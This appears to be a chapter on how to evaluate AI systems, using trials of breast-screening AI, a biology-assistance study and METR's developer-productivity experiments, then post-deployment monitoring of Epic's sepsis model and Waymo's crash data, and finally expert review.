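Trials of very different systems require the same basic decisions. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report a Swedish trial of AI that helps radiologists look for breast cancer. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory work. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*,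 Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI, tested whether AI speeds up programmers.

| Choice | Breast screening | Biology laboratory | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Real: a national screening programme | Mock: set tasks in a study laboratory | Real: the developers' own projects |
| Participants | 105,934 women | 153 beginners | 16 experienced developers |
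| Compared with | Two radiologists without AI | The internet without language models | Work without generative AI |
| Unit of randomisation | The woman | The participant | The task (246 in all) |
| Main outcome | Cancers that appear between screenings | Completing a core set of tasks | Time per task |
| AI version | One version of one product | Current models from three companies, with new ones added | Whatever tools the developers chose |

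Testing a system in a real setting exposes it to the habits and interruptions that affect its usefulness, but gives researchers less control than a mock setting. In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024), 96 Google engineers worked on the same programming task, and those with AI finished about 21% faster, although the confidence interval was wide. Giving everyone the same task makes their results easy to compare, but the task may suit the AI unusually well. Becker and colleagues make this criticism of an earlier experiment in which programmers built a very basic web server, since models had probably been trained on many similar programs.

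The participants in a field trial should resemble the eventual users. In the Swedish trial, the women were randomly assigned to groups, but the radiologists used the AI, so the result also depends on the radiologists' experience.

What a field trial measures depends on what the system is compared with. In one trial, beginners without language models could still use search engines and online videos, so the trial measured what access to the models added to internet access. A hospital's chatbot would probably look better compared with no advice than with a telephone line staffed by nurses.

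Randomising individuals is usually simplest, but one group can influence the other. If nurses see the chatbot's advice to half their patients, they may start to give similar advice to the rest. The hospital could instead randomise whole clinics, but patients at the same clinic tend to resemble each other, so the trial would need more patients. With m patients per clinic and a correlation of ρ between patients at the same clinic, the required number of patients grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For 20 patients per clinic and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95. METR randomised tasks rather than people. Each developer worked both with and without AI, so differences between fast and slow programmers affected the result less.

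Researchers also need an outcome measure that AI cannot raise without being useful. Becker and colleagues cite field studies in which AI increased measures such as lines of code by 14% to 51%, but point out that AI can just make code longer. METR avoided this problem by defining each task before randomising it and then measuring how long it took. Measuring speed alone can still miss important effects. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) had people build a website and later tested their understanding of the code. Coding agents made them more productive but harmed their understanding.

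Finally, researchers have to decide whether to keep the same version of the system throughout the trial. If the supplier updates it halfway through, the result is an average over two systems. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends fixing the version, but the supplier may have replaced that version by the time the results appear.

### How many people a trial needs

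In the hospital's trial with 20 patients per group, 60% chose the right course of action with the chatbot and 45% without it. Suppose those percentages are the true ones. The hospital wants at most a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none, and a 90% chance of detecting the real one, known as the trial's power. The number of patients it needs in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

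where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 1.28 from the 90% power. Here, n = 10.5 × (0.24 + 0.2475)/0.0225, or about 228 patients per group. If one patient in ten drops out, the hospital should recruit 254.

Detecting a smaller effect requires a much larger trial. If the chatbot raised the success rate only from 45% to 52.5%, half the original gain, the hospital would need about 930 patients per group. A stricter standard of proof also requires more patients. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends accepting only a 0.5% risk of a false positive for novel claims about AI, which would raise the original 228 patients per group to about 360.

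The hospital has to guess both success rates before the trial begins. If the guesses are wrong, the trial may be far too small.

### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Swedish researchers randomly assigned women at four screening sites to one of two procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read each woman's X-rays. In the other, AI first rated the risk of cancer, then one radiologist read the low-risk cases and two read the high-risk ones, with suspicious areas marked by the AI. The table combines the trial's rates with the counts in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

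| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. The researchers chose them as the main outcome because some of the extra cancers found at screening may grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman. A fall in interval cancers would be better evidence that screening had caught dangerous cancers earlier.

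The rate of interval cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to test non-inferiority, meaning that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a set margin, in this case 20%. The AI procedure passed because the upper limit of the interval corresponds to an 18% increase. But the interval also includes a ratio of 1, meaning no difference, so the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. Nevertheless, ecancer attributes the 12% reduction to AI.

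A "no worse" result can still justify using AI if it saves work. An earlier analysis of the same trial found that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that a planned safety check, made before the trial was complete, covered the first 80,033 women and found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without. This was reassuring evidence that radiologists with AI were not finding fewer cancers.

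Sensitivity is the share of all known cancers that radiologists found at screening, which was 338 of 420 (80.5%) with AI and 262 of 355 (73.8%) without. The difference was statistically significant, but most of the increase came from extra detections, so it does not mean that AI prevented a similar share of missed cancers. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer interval cancers appeared afterwards. If the number of interval cancers had stayed at 93, sensitivity would still have risen to 338 of 431, or 78.4%.

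Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers. Some of the extra detections may be due to chance. Others were probably cancers that would have been found at a later screening or would never have caused harm. Two years of follow-up is not enough to distinguish these possibilities. Kristina Lång, the trial's lead author, told ecancer that later screening rounds would help to show the long-term benefits and risks.

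### Beginners in a biology laboratory

Hong and colleagues' trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants, mostly undergraduates, worked alone on set laboratory tasks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading language models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

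Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core set of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, but this is weak evidence that the models had no effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

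The trial was too small because the researchers had expected many more people to succeed. They planned for success rates of 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them. They used a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement, so 1.645 replaces 1.96 in the formula. This gives 73 people per group, close to the 75 they planned. Subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted lower rates, 12.0% without language models and 27.0% with them, which would have required about 115 people per group. Even those predictions were too high. At the success rate seen without language models, the researchers would have needed about 350 people per group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling.

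Success or failure on the whole set of tasks was also a coarse measure because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues therefore looked at how far participants got, and those with language models tended to complete more of the intermediate steps. They also pooled all the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is more useful for planning another trial than for settling the question.

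### Programmers who expected to be faster

METR's first trial ran from February to June 2025. The 16 developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and METR paid them $150 an hour. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed for each task. When it was, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, but they could choose not to use AI.

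Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had predicted the opposite, and so had outside experts who knew the study's design.

| Source | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecasts before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimates after the study | −20% |
| Forecasts by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecasts by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Measured result | +19% |

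The developers were reasonably good at judging which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.59 for tasks without AI and 0.64 for tasks with it. But they were wrong about the AI's effect, and still believed after the study that it had saved them time. A supplier's survey of satisfied users is therefore poor evidence that a tool makes them faster.

Since the developers could choose not to use AI, they must often have used it when it did not save time. Some told METR that AI made the work easier, which might be a good enough reason to use it. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including excessive optimism about AI, the developers' deep knowledge of their projects, and unreliable output. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The researchers warn that they had too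 little data to test the explanations separately.

The size of the slowdown is uncertain too, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.03. That meets the usual threshold of 0.05 but not the 0.005 that *Principles and Guidelines* recommends for novel claims. In the raw data, tasks with AI took 34% longer, but they also happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts. The estimated slowdown is 19% after adjusting for this difference in difficulty.

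### Why METR's second trial was unreliable

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It kept the basic design and recruited 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, who worked on more than 800 tasks. In METR's (2026) estimates, a negative number means that AI saved time.

| Developers | Period | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
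| Original 16 | Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the original developers | From August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers | From August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include no effect. More importantly, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) calls the new data an unreliable signal, mainly because more developers refused to take part if they had to do some of their work without AI. The developers who expected the most from AI were therefore the most likely to be missing. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common.

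In surveys, 30% to 50% of the developers who did take part said they had not submitted certain tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. This also happened to some extent in the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes withholding tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having them assigned to "no AI".

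Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI would save no time on seven of them and 80% of the time on the other three, cutting the total by 24%. If the developer withholds those three tasks from the trial, the researchers will measure no saving, even if they randomise the other seven perfectly.

Some developers also abandoned tasks after learning that they could not use AI, and one completed none of those tasks. This can make the two groups of tasks unequal, whereas withholding tasks before the coin flip limits which tasks the result applies to. If developers drop the hardest tasks when they cannot use AI, the remaining tasks in that group will take less time on average, and AI will seem less useful than it is.

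Task times had become hard to measure because developers who ran several AI agents at once often worked on something unrelated while they waited for an agent to finish. Some found it difficult to say how long each task had taken. Some also reported differences in quality between work done with and without AI, such as the number of tests they wrote, so tasks that took the same time did not always produce comparable work.

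METR believes that AI probably sped up developers by early 2026 and that its own estimates are likely too low. Nobody can calculate how far off they are from the tasks that remain in the data, but TFD (2026) made a rough estimate in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. The whole sample showed a 6% speed-up, and the developer who gained most had an estimated speed-up of 25%. TFD assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and resembled the most favourable cases in the data, which raised the overall figure to about 20%. Even this could be too low if developers held back many tasks like the one that AI cut from 20 hours to two.

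By November 2026, METR was trying a design in which nobody has to work without AI. In its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active work to make the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

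This removes the main reason for refusing, and because participants share a task, they have none of their own to hold back. But the pilot measures the gain from one model to another, so it can't show how much faster people are with AI than without it. It also used only one set task, and gains there may not carry over to a job. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) studied developers' everyday work, without set tasks, and found that higher-scoring models did not increase the amount of work done.

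### Threats that are specific to AI

Drug trials also suffer from refusals and dropouts, but AI trials have additional difficulties. People in the control group can often use a similar system for free on their own phones. In the biology trial, the researchers blocked language models on the study's computers and network, but four of the 76 people in the control group still reported occasionally using AI to help them study. Excluding those four did not change the conclusions. METR found three cases of forbidden AI use in 54 screen recordings. This was less of a risk in the Swedish trial, since women at a screening site cannot run the hospital's software on their own X-rays.

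Even modest AI use in the control group makes a benefit harder to detect. Suppose a fifth of the hospital's control patients ask another chatbot at home and benefit as much as the treatment group. The control group's success rate rises from 45% to 48%, the gap between the groups shrinks from 15 points to 12, and the hospital needs about 360 patients per group instead of 228.

Whether it matters that control patients use other chatbots depends on what the hospital wants to know. To find out whether chatbots help at all, it should keep the control group from using them. If it wants to know whether its own chatbot improves on what patients already do, the control group should include patients who ask another chatbot. Bean and colleagues took the second approach in their medical chatbot experiment.

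Suppliers can also replace the model during a trial. The biology trial started in late June 2025 and added GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. These additions kept the comparison close to what the public could use, but the result can't be attributed to any single model. In METR's first trial, the developers chose their own tools while new models were coming out. The participant who described holding back tasks also found that the later models needed much less guidance, and thought a slowdown was more plausible at the start of the study than a few months later.

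A short trial may also underestimate how much a system will help users later if they are still learning to use it. Only 44% of METR's first group had used Cursor before, but they were slowed down about as much as the others, and METR saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. In the biology trial, everyone had four hours of training with language models before randomisation. Participants who used the models more were not clearly more successful on the one task where the researchers could check this. Neither finding rules out gains from months of practice or better training.

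Users can also get out of practice at working without AI. One developer in METR's second trial compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. If such users do the control tasks more slowly than they once would have, part of the measured benefit of AI comes from their lost skill. A company may want to count that part when deciding whether to keep its AI tools, but should not count it when deciding whether to introduce them.

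### One version, one population and one workflow

A trial that avoids all these problems still measures performance only under the conditions in which it took place. *Principles and Guidelines* suggests stating the people, system, effect size, comparison and period with each result. The Swedish trial's result might be stated as follows. Among women screened at four Swedish sites in 2021 and 2022, AI support for moderately to highly experienced radiologists raised sensitivity by 6.7 percentage points over two years of follow-up, compared with double reading without AI. The 95% confidence interval is about 1 to 13 points. The trial used one AI product and one type of X-ray machine.

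Each part of that statement limits the conclusion. Less experienced radiologists might miss cancers that the AI failed to mark, or follow the AI when it was wrong. In a country where one radiologist normally reads each X-ray, the same AI would replace a different procedure and might add work instead of saving it.

The programming trials differ in similar ways. In 2024, Paradis and colleagues found that AI sped up Google engineers on a set task, while in 2025 METR found that it slowed down experts working on their own large projects. Both results could be correct. METR says that AI could still bring large gains on small new projects or in unfamiliar code, and that better AI could reverse the slowdown even for the same developers.

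Breast screening also shows the effect an update can have. The trial used version 1.7.0 of the AI product Transpara, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran versions 1.7 and 2.1 on the same 117,709 examinations from Norway's screening programme. Both versions rate the risk of cancer from 1 to 10.

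| Examinations that received the highest score, 10 | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All examinations | 10.1% | 10.7% |
| Cancers that radiologists had found at screening | 87.1% | 93.5% |
| Interval cancers | 45.0% | 44.5% |
| False alarms by radiologists | 25.2% | 31.4% |

Version 2.1 gave the highest score to more of the cancers that radiologists had found, but also to more of the women they had recalled unnecessarily. Of the 200 interval cancers, 23 rose to a score of 10 and 24 fell from it, so the new version flagged about as many missed cancers as before, but not all the same ones.

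If a clinic reserved second readings for examinations with a score of 10, the update would change which women got one. The Norwegian radiologists had read these X-rays years earlier without seeing either set of scores, so the comparison cannot show how they would have responded to them. It suggests that the newer version ranks risk at least as well as the older one, but it does not suggest that the trial's 80.5% still applies.

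Repeating the trial for every update would be impractical. Women began joining the Swedish trial in April 2021, and its main result appeared in January 2026, when version 2.1 had been available to clinics for a year. Lång recommends that hospitals introduce AI cautiously and monitor it continuously, to see how its effects differ between screening programmes and change over time.

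## Observation after deployment

Once a system is in use, its operator can see how it performs on real cases, often many more than any trial could include. But people aren't randomly assigned to use it, as they are in the best field trials, so those who use it may differ from those who don't. The operator also never learns of many failures.

### Ways of recording use

In silent running, a system processes live cases but nobody acts on its output. A hospital could have its chatbot draft a reply to every message that patients send to the nurses, let the nurses answer as usual, and compare the replies later. This tests the chatbot on current messages without risk to patients, but it can't show what patients would do with the advice.

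In a staged release, the operator starts with a few users and adds more if the results are good. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* describes a model that predicts deaths after surgery. Its developers ran it on live cases and piloted it with clinicians in some of them. The model's AUROC, a measure of how well it ranks patients by risk, was slightly lower than in the original study. That study included outpatients as well as inpatients, so the difference in patients may partly explain the drop.

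Logs record a system's inputs and outputs. Operators can plot a measure of performance over time and investigate values outside its normal range, but the logs must contain the information needed for the investigation. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* reports that a hospital's software did not store the model's inputs by default, to protect privacy, so for the later part of the study the researchers could plot performance but could not describe the patients included in the measurements.

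Incident reports describe failures that somebody noticed. They can reveal a new kind of failure, but calculating a failure rate also requires knowing how often people used the system. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculated 1.67 incidents per million miles for self-driving cars. The incidents came from several jurisdictions and included near misses, while the miles came only from California, so the figure can't be compared with a human crash rate. Reports of chatbot failures are likely to be even less complete, since a patient who gets bad advice may never find out that it was bad.

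Operators can also compare their records with a matched baseline, such as the crash rate of human drivers on similar roads.

### Monitoring and protection

Myllyaho and colleagues use the term "continuous validation" for both monitoring a deployed system and protecting people from its failures. Of the 90 papers they reviewed, 14 covered this stage, and the table shows the methods they described. One paper described two methods.

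| Method | Example from the review | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Failure monitor | A self-driving car warns its human driver when a component shows signs of failure | 4 |
| Safety channel (a backup that takes over) | A backup slows the car when another vehicle is too close in front | 5 |
| Redundancy | A car's controller has a duplicate of every component | 1 |
| Voting | Several components of an assembly robot vote on which movement a person has made | 1 |
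| Output limits | A car cannot change lanes when another vehicle is beside it | 2 |
| Input limits | A tool that assigns error reports to teams ignores certain common words | 2 |

Only the failure monitor is mainly meant to alert someone to a problem. The other methods make failures less likely or limit their harm, and they can hide how often the main system fails. For example, if a backup brakes in time, the crash statistics will not show that the main controller failed.

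The same safeguards can provide evidence if the operator counts how often they are triggered. Suppose a filter removes drug doses from the hospital chatbot's answers. If it has to remove doses twice as often after an update, the new model may be worse at following its instructions, even though no patient has seen a dose.

The count of 14 probably understates how common these methods are. As Myllyaho and colleagues point out, many papers described a system only up to its initial validation, and 13 of the other 76 mainly presented a tool or method for that stage.

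### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released a model that warns hospital staff about patients at risk. Epic had developed and validated it on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* gives Epic's accuracy figures as 76% to 83%, which correspond to an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

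Hundreds of hospitals had adopted a proprietary sepsis prediction model by the time researchers at the University of Michigan published an outside test of it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) covered 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis, and found an AUROC of only 0.63. The model missed 67% of sepsis cases and raised alerts for 18% of patients. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) cites these figures as an example of strong internal results not carrying over to use.

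In 1,000 such stays, about 70 patients would have sepsis, and the model would catch 23 of them. It would raise alerts for about 180 patients, so about one alert in eight would be correct. Choosing the same number of patients at random would catch about 13 cases.

Much of the disagreement concerned what to count as sepsis. One of the Michigan researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which are imprecise about when the illness began (University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). The researchers also left out predictions made after a clinician had intervened. This exclusion matters because the model used antibiotic orders as an input, so some of its apparent success may have come from recognising cases that doctors already suspected. Epic replied that a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses. A higher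 threshold would reduce false alarms, but the model would also miss more cases.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. It is a different kind of model, uses a clinical definition of sepsis, and is trained on each hospital's own data. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

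Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared versions 1 and 2 of the model across 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. Version 2 sent the alerts, while version 1 ran without sending any.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, lowest to highest site | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis, when the model caught 60% of cases | 7–14% | 13–26% |

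Version 2 was better at every site, but most of the patients it flagged still did not have sepsis. The results also depend on whether researchers count hospital stays or individual scores. The table counts each stay once, although the model calculates a new score every 15 minutes. When they counted individual scores, Wong and colleagues found that staff would have had to evaluate between 24 and 69 alerts for each one that correctly predicted sepsis within four hours.

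Version 2 does not give reliable predictions in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so these figures exclude people who developed sepsis in that time. At Michigan they made up 30% of all sepsis cases, so catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of the total.

Using the model can also change the data that researchers judge it by. The study counted a case as sepsis only if doctors had ordered antibiotics and a culture. If an alert prompted those orders, it could help turn a borderline patient into a sepsis case, and the alert would then look correct. A useful alert can also look like a false alarm, because clinicians may prevent the outcome a model predicted, as Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) point out in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*.

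Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels after the switch, which suggests the new alerts did not greatly change how often patients met the definition. Running both versions silently would have been a cleaner test, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. The study also did not examine whether the alerts reduced deaths.

### When the users change

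A system's measured failure rate can rise even as the system improves. Suppose doctors review 1,000 of the hospital chatbot's conversations in spring. Over the summer, the supplier updates the model, and the hospital starts recommending the chatbot to patients with several illnesses, who are harder to advise. The doctors review another 1,000 conversations in autumn.

| Conversations with bad advice | Patients with one complaint | Patients with several illnesses | All |
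|---|---|---|---|
| Spring, old model | 45 of 900 (5%) | 25 of 100 (25%) | 70 of 1,000 (7.0%) |
| Autumn, new model | 24 of 600 (4%) | 80 of 400 (20%) | 104 of 1,000 (10.4%) |

Bad advice became less common in both groups, but the overall rate rose by almost half because more of the patients were difficult to advise. To compare the models fairly, the hospital can apply the autumn rates to the spring mix of patients. This gives 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 20% = 5.6%, lower than the original 7.0%. The improvement could still be due to chance because the doctors saw so few patients with several illnesses in spring. The correction also works only if the hospital recorded which patients had several illnesses.

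The original Epic model performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. But a change in the patient population does not always make a model less accurate. In the study with missing inputs, hospital admissions fell during the COVID-19 pandemic without a significant effect on the model's performance. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* found only minor drift between 2016 and 2019 in a model used across the US veterans' health system.

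### Crashes in a driverless fleet

The largest public comparison of this kind concerns Waymo's driverless taxis. Waymo's latest data cover 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Loupia (2026) reports in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* that in September the company also expressed the results as a number of crashes avoided, for the first time.

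| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human baseline, per million miles | Difference | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | −99% to −85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | −85% to −77% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | −85% to −79% |

*The intervals are calculated from Waymo's approximate crash counts (3, 80 and 183) and treat the human baseline as exact.*

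The interval for serious crashes is the widest because it is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with 58 expected from human drivers. Waymo also needs a police report to confirm that an injury was serious, and leaves the status as "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. Three more confirmed cases would reduce the difference from 95% to about 90%.

The total distance is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for a fleet with no fatal crashes. But Waymo's headline comparison combines deaths with serious injuries, so it does not show how the death rate compares. The miles also span several years of software changes, with at least 90 million, about a third, driven in the first half of 2026. A fault in the newest version might therefore barely affect the overall rate at first.

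The benefit varies by type of crash. The table shows the main types of crash with an injury.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |

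Rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. In most of these rear-end crashes, another vehicle probably hit the taxi. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) studied reports from all US operators of automated driving systems for 2021 to 2024. Among the more serious rear-end crashes, the driverless car hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit it (95% confidence interval 5 to 23). For human drivers, the two numbers are equal.

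Driverless cars might be hit from behind more often if they brake abruptly. Jang found that driverless cars were stationary at impact in 52% of rear-end crashes, compared with 65% for human-driven cars, so there was no sign that unusual stops were causing them to be hit more often. This comparison would not identify cases where a car braked hard but was still moving when it was hit.

### Disputes over the human baseline

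Waymo has to report any contact that causes damage or injury, whereas the figures for human drivers come from police records. To narrow this difference in reporting, Waymo raises the human injury crash rate using a national estimate that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, compared with 82% with it.

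Waymo also adjusts the human baseline for the parts of each city where its taxis drive most. The human injury rates range from 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, while Waymo's rates range only from 0.52 to 0.86. Most of the differences between cities in Waymo's reported benefit therefore come from the baseline.

Injury comparisons also favour driverless cars because they are often empty. In Jang's data, 52% of driverless crashes happened with no passenger in the car. In one comparison, someone was injured in 28% of driverless crashes and 66% of crashes with human drivers. When Jang counted only driverless cars with passengers, their injury rate rose to 44%, which removed about 42% of the gap. This correction is rough because passenger trips may differ from empty ones in route and time of day.

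Waymo also outperforms other baselines. An analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo than for human drivers in general, and still 90% fewer than for drivers of newer cars with modern safety features, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) independently studied about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. These crashes were serious enough to report to the police, whether or not anyone was hurt. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Waymo had a higher rate than human drivers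 in Austin. Waymo's later data show 84% fewer injury crashes there, but they cover a longer period and a different type of crash.

None of these comparisons shows how the taxis would perform elsewhere. Waymo's human baseline excludes motorways, and according to Quartz (2026), analysts object that the taxis drive only on city roads the company has already mapped.

### Compliance data read as performance

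Regulators often collect data to find problems, and others then use it to rank systems. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens with self-driving cars. California has required companies to report their test mileage and every "disengagement", when a test driver takes over or the automated system shuts off. A company that tests on difficult streets, or tells its drivers to take over early, may report more disengagements than a company with a worse system. The state's motor vehicle department says the reports describe each company's activity and are not meant for comparing companies.

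Jang's study uses crash reports that a federal order requires from all US operators. These reports can alert regulators to a dangerous fault, but they do not include the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. Companies may also submit several reports about one crash. Jang removed duplicates, earlier versions and crashes outside the study's scope, which reduced 3,773 filings to 2,668 separate crashes.

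Operators also fill in the forms differently. Waymo enters "None" as the type of driver when a car is driverless, while its former competitor Cruise entered a remote operator. A researcher who selected only crashes marked "None" from 2021 to 2024 would get 455 from Waymo and one from all other operators combined. Records of towed cars are misleading too. In 791 crashes only the automated car was towed, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle was. Jang attributes this to companies towing any car that cannot resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight.

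Similar misreadings occur in medicine. Health Education England, which trained staff for the National Health Service, interviewed people who buy, use and develop medical AI. Interviewees said many suppliers presented regulatory certification as evidence of performance. At the time, UK certification required neither an independent test on outside data nor a study of the system in clinical use.

Lin and colleagues recommend deciding what claim the data should support before analysing them. An evaluator would then specify the outcome, the amount of use, the conditions and the comparison group, and check how the data were recorded. To support a claim that 95% of patients get good advice from its chatbot, the hospital would need to review a random sample of conversations and find out what happened to those patients, rather than rely on a count of complaints.

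This kind of evaluation often depends on data that only the operator has. Few driverless operators publish their mileage, so Jang compared types of crashes instead of crash rates. Waymo publishes its mileage and the identifiers of the crash reports it uses, so outsiders can check its counts. It still chooses which results to feature, and in June 2025 it refocused its website on the most severe outcomes, according to its release notes (Waymo, 2025). Figures for minor crashes can still be downloaded.

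## Expert review: how it is done and how far experts agree

In an expert review, people who know the field and did not build the AI system judge it or its outputs. Many systems need this kind of review because they produce work, such as treatment plans or research summaries, that nobody can score by counting, whereas Waymo can count crashes and a screening programme can count cancers. A review carries more weight if other experts would probably have reached the same verdict, and researchers have measured how often experts agree.

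### Four ways to use experts

The hospital could ask experts for four kinds of help with its chatbot. Before the software is finished, the hospital could show doctors a demonstration and ask what they would need from it. Once the chatbot works, doctors could grade a sample of its answers. They could also answer the same questions without seeing the chatbot's advice, so that the hospital can compare their answers with the chatbot's. Finally, outside specialists could examine the supplier's whole safety case, which is the argument and evidence that the chatbot is safe to release.

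The emergency-planning tool in Myllyaho and colleagues' review is an example of the demonstration approach. Its developers interviewed fire officers about the delays and shortcomings they could tolerate, and the officers also said which features would help them. The officers considered lower accuracy acceptable, which gave the developers thresholds for later tests. A benchmark can measure such a tool's accuracy but can't determine what level is sufficient. However, the interviews recorded only what the officers expected to tolerate, and they might feel differently during a real fire.

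### Organising a review

The choice of reviewers affects what a review finds. Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, interviewed 18 specialists about validating AI agents that help develop drugs. Technical specialists put more emphasis on matters such as which tools an agent may use, while clinical and operational staff more often emphasised whether the agent suited the workflow and who was accountable for it. A panel from only one of these groups could easily neglect the other's concerns.

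Seniority may also affect experts' judgments. *ClinConsensus* (2026) compared two groups of physicians on 82,500 decisions about whether models' answers met written criteria. In one group, 80 of the 90 physicians were still in specialist training, while all 45 in the other had finished it. Agreement between the groups was substantial but uneven.

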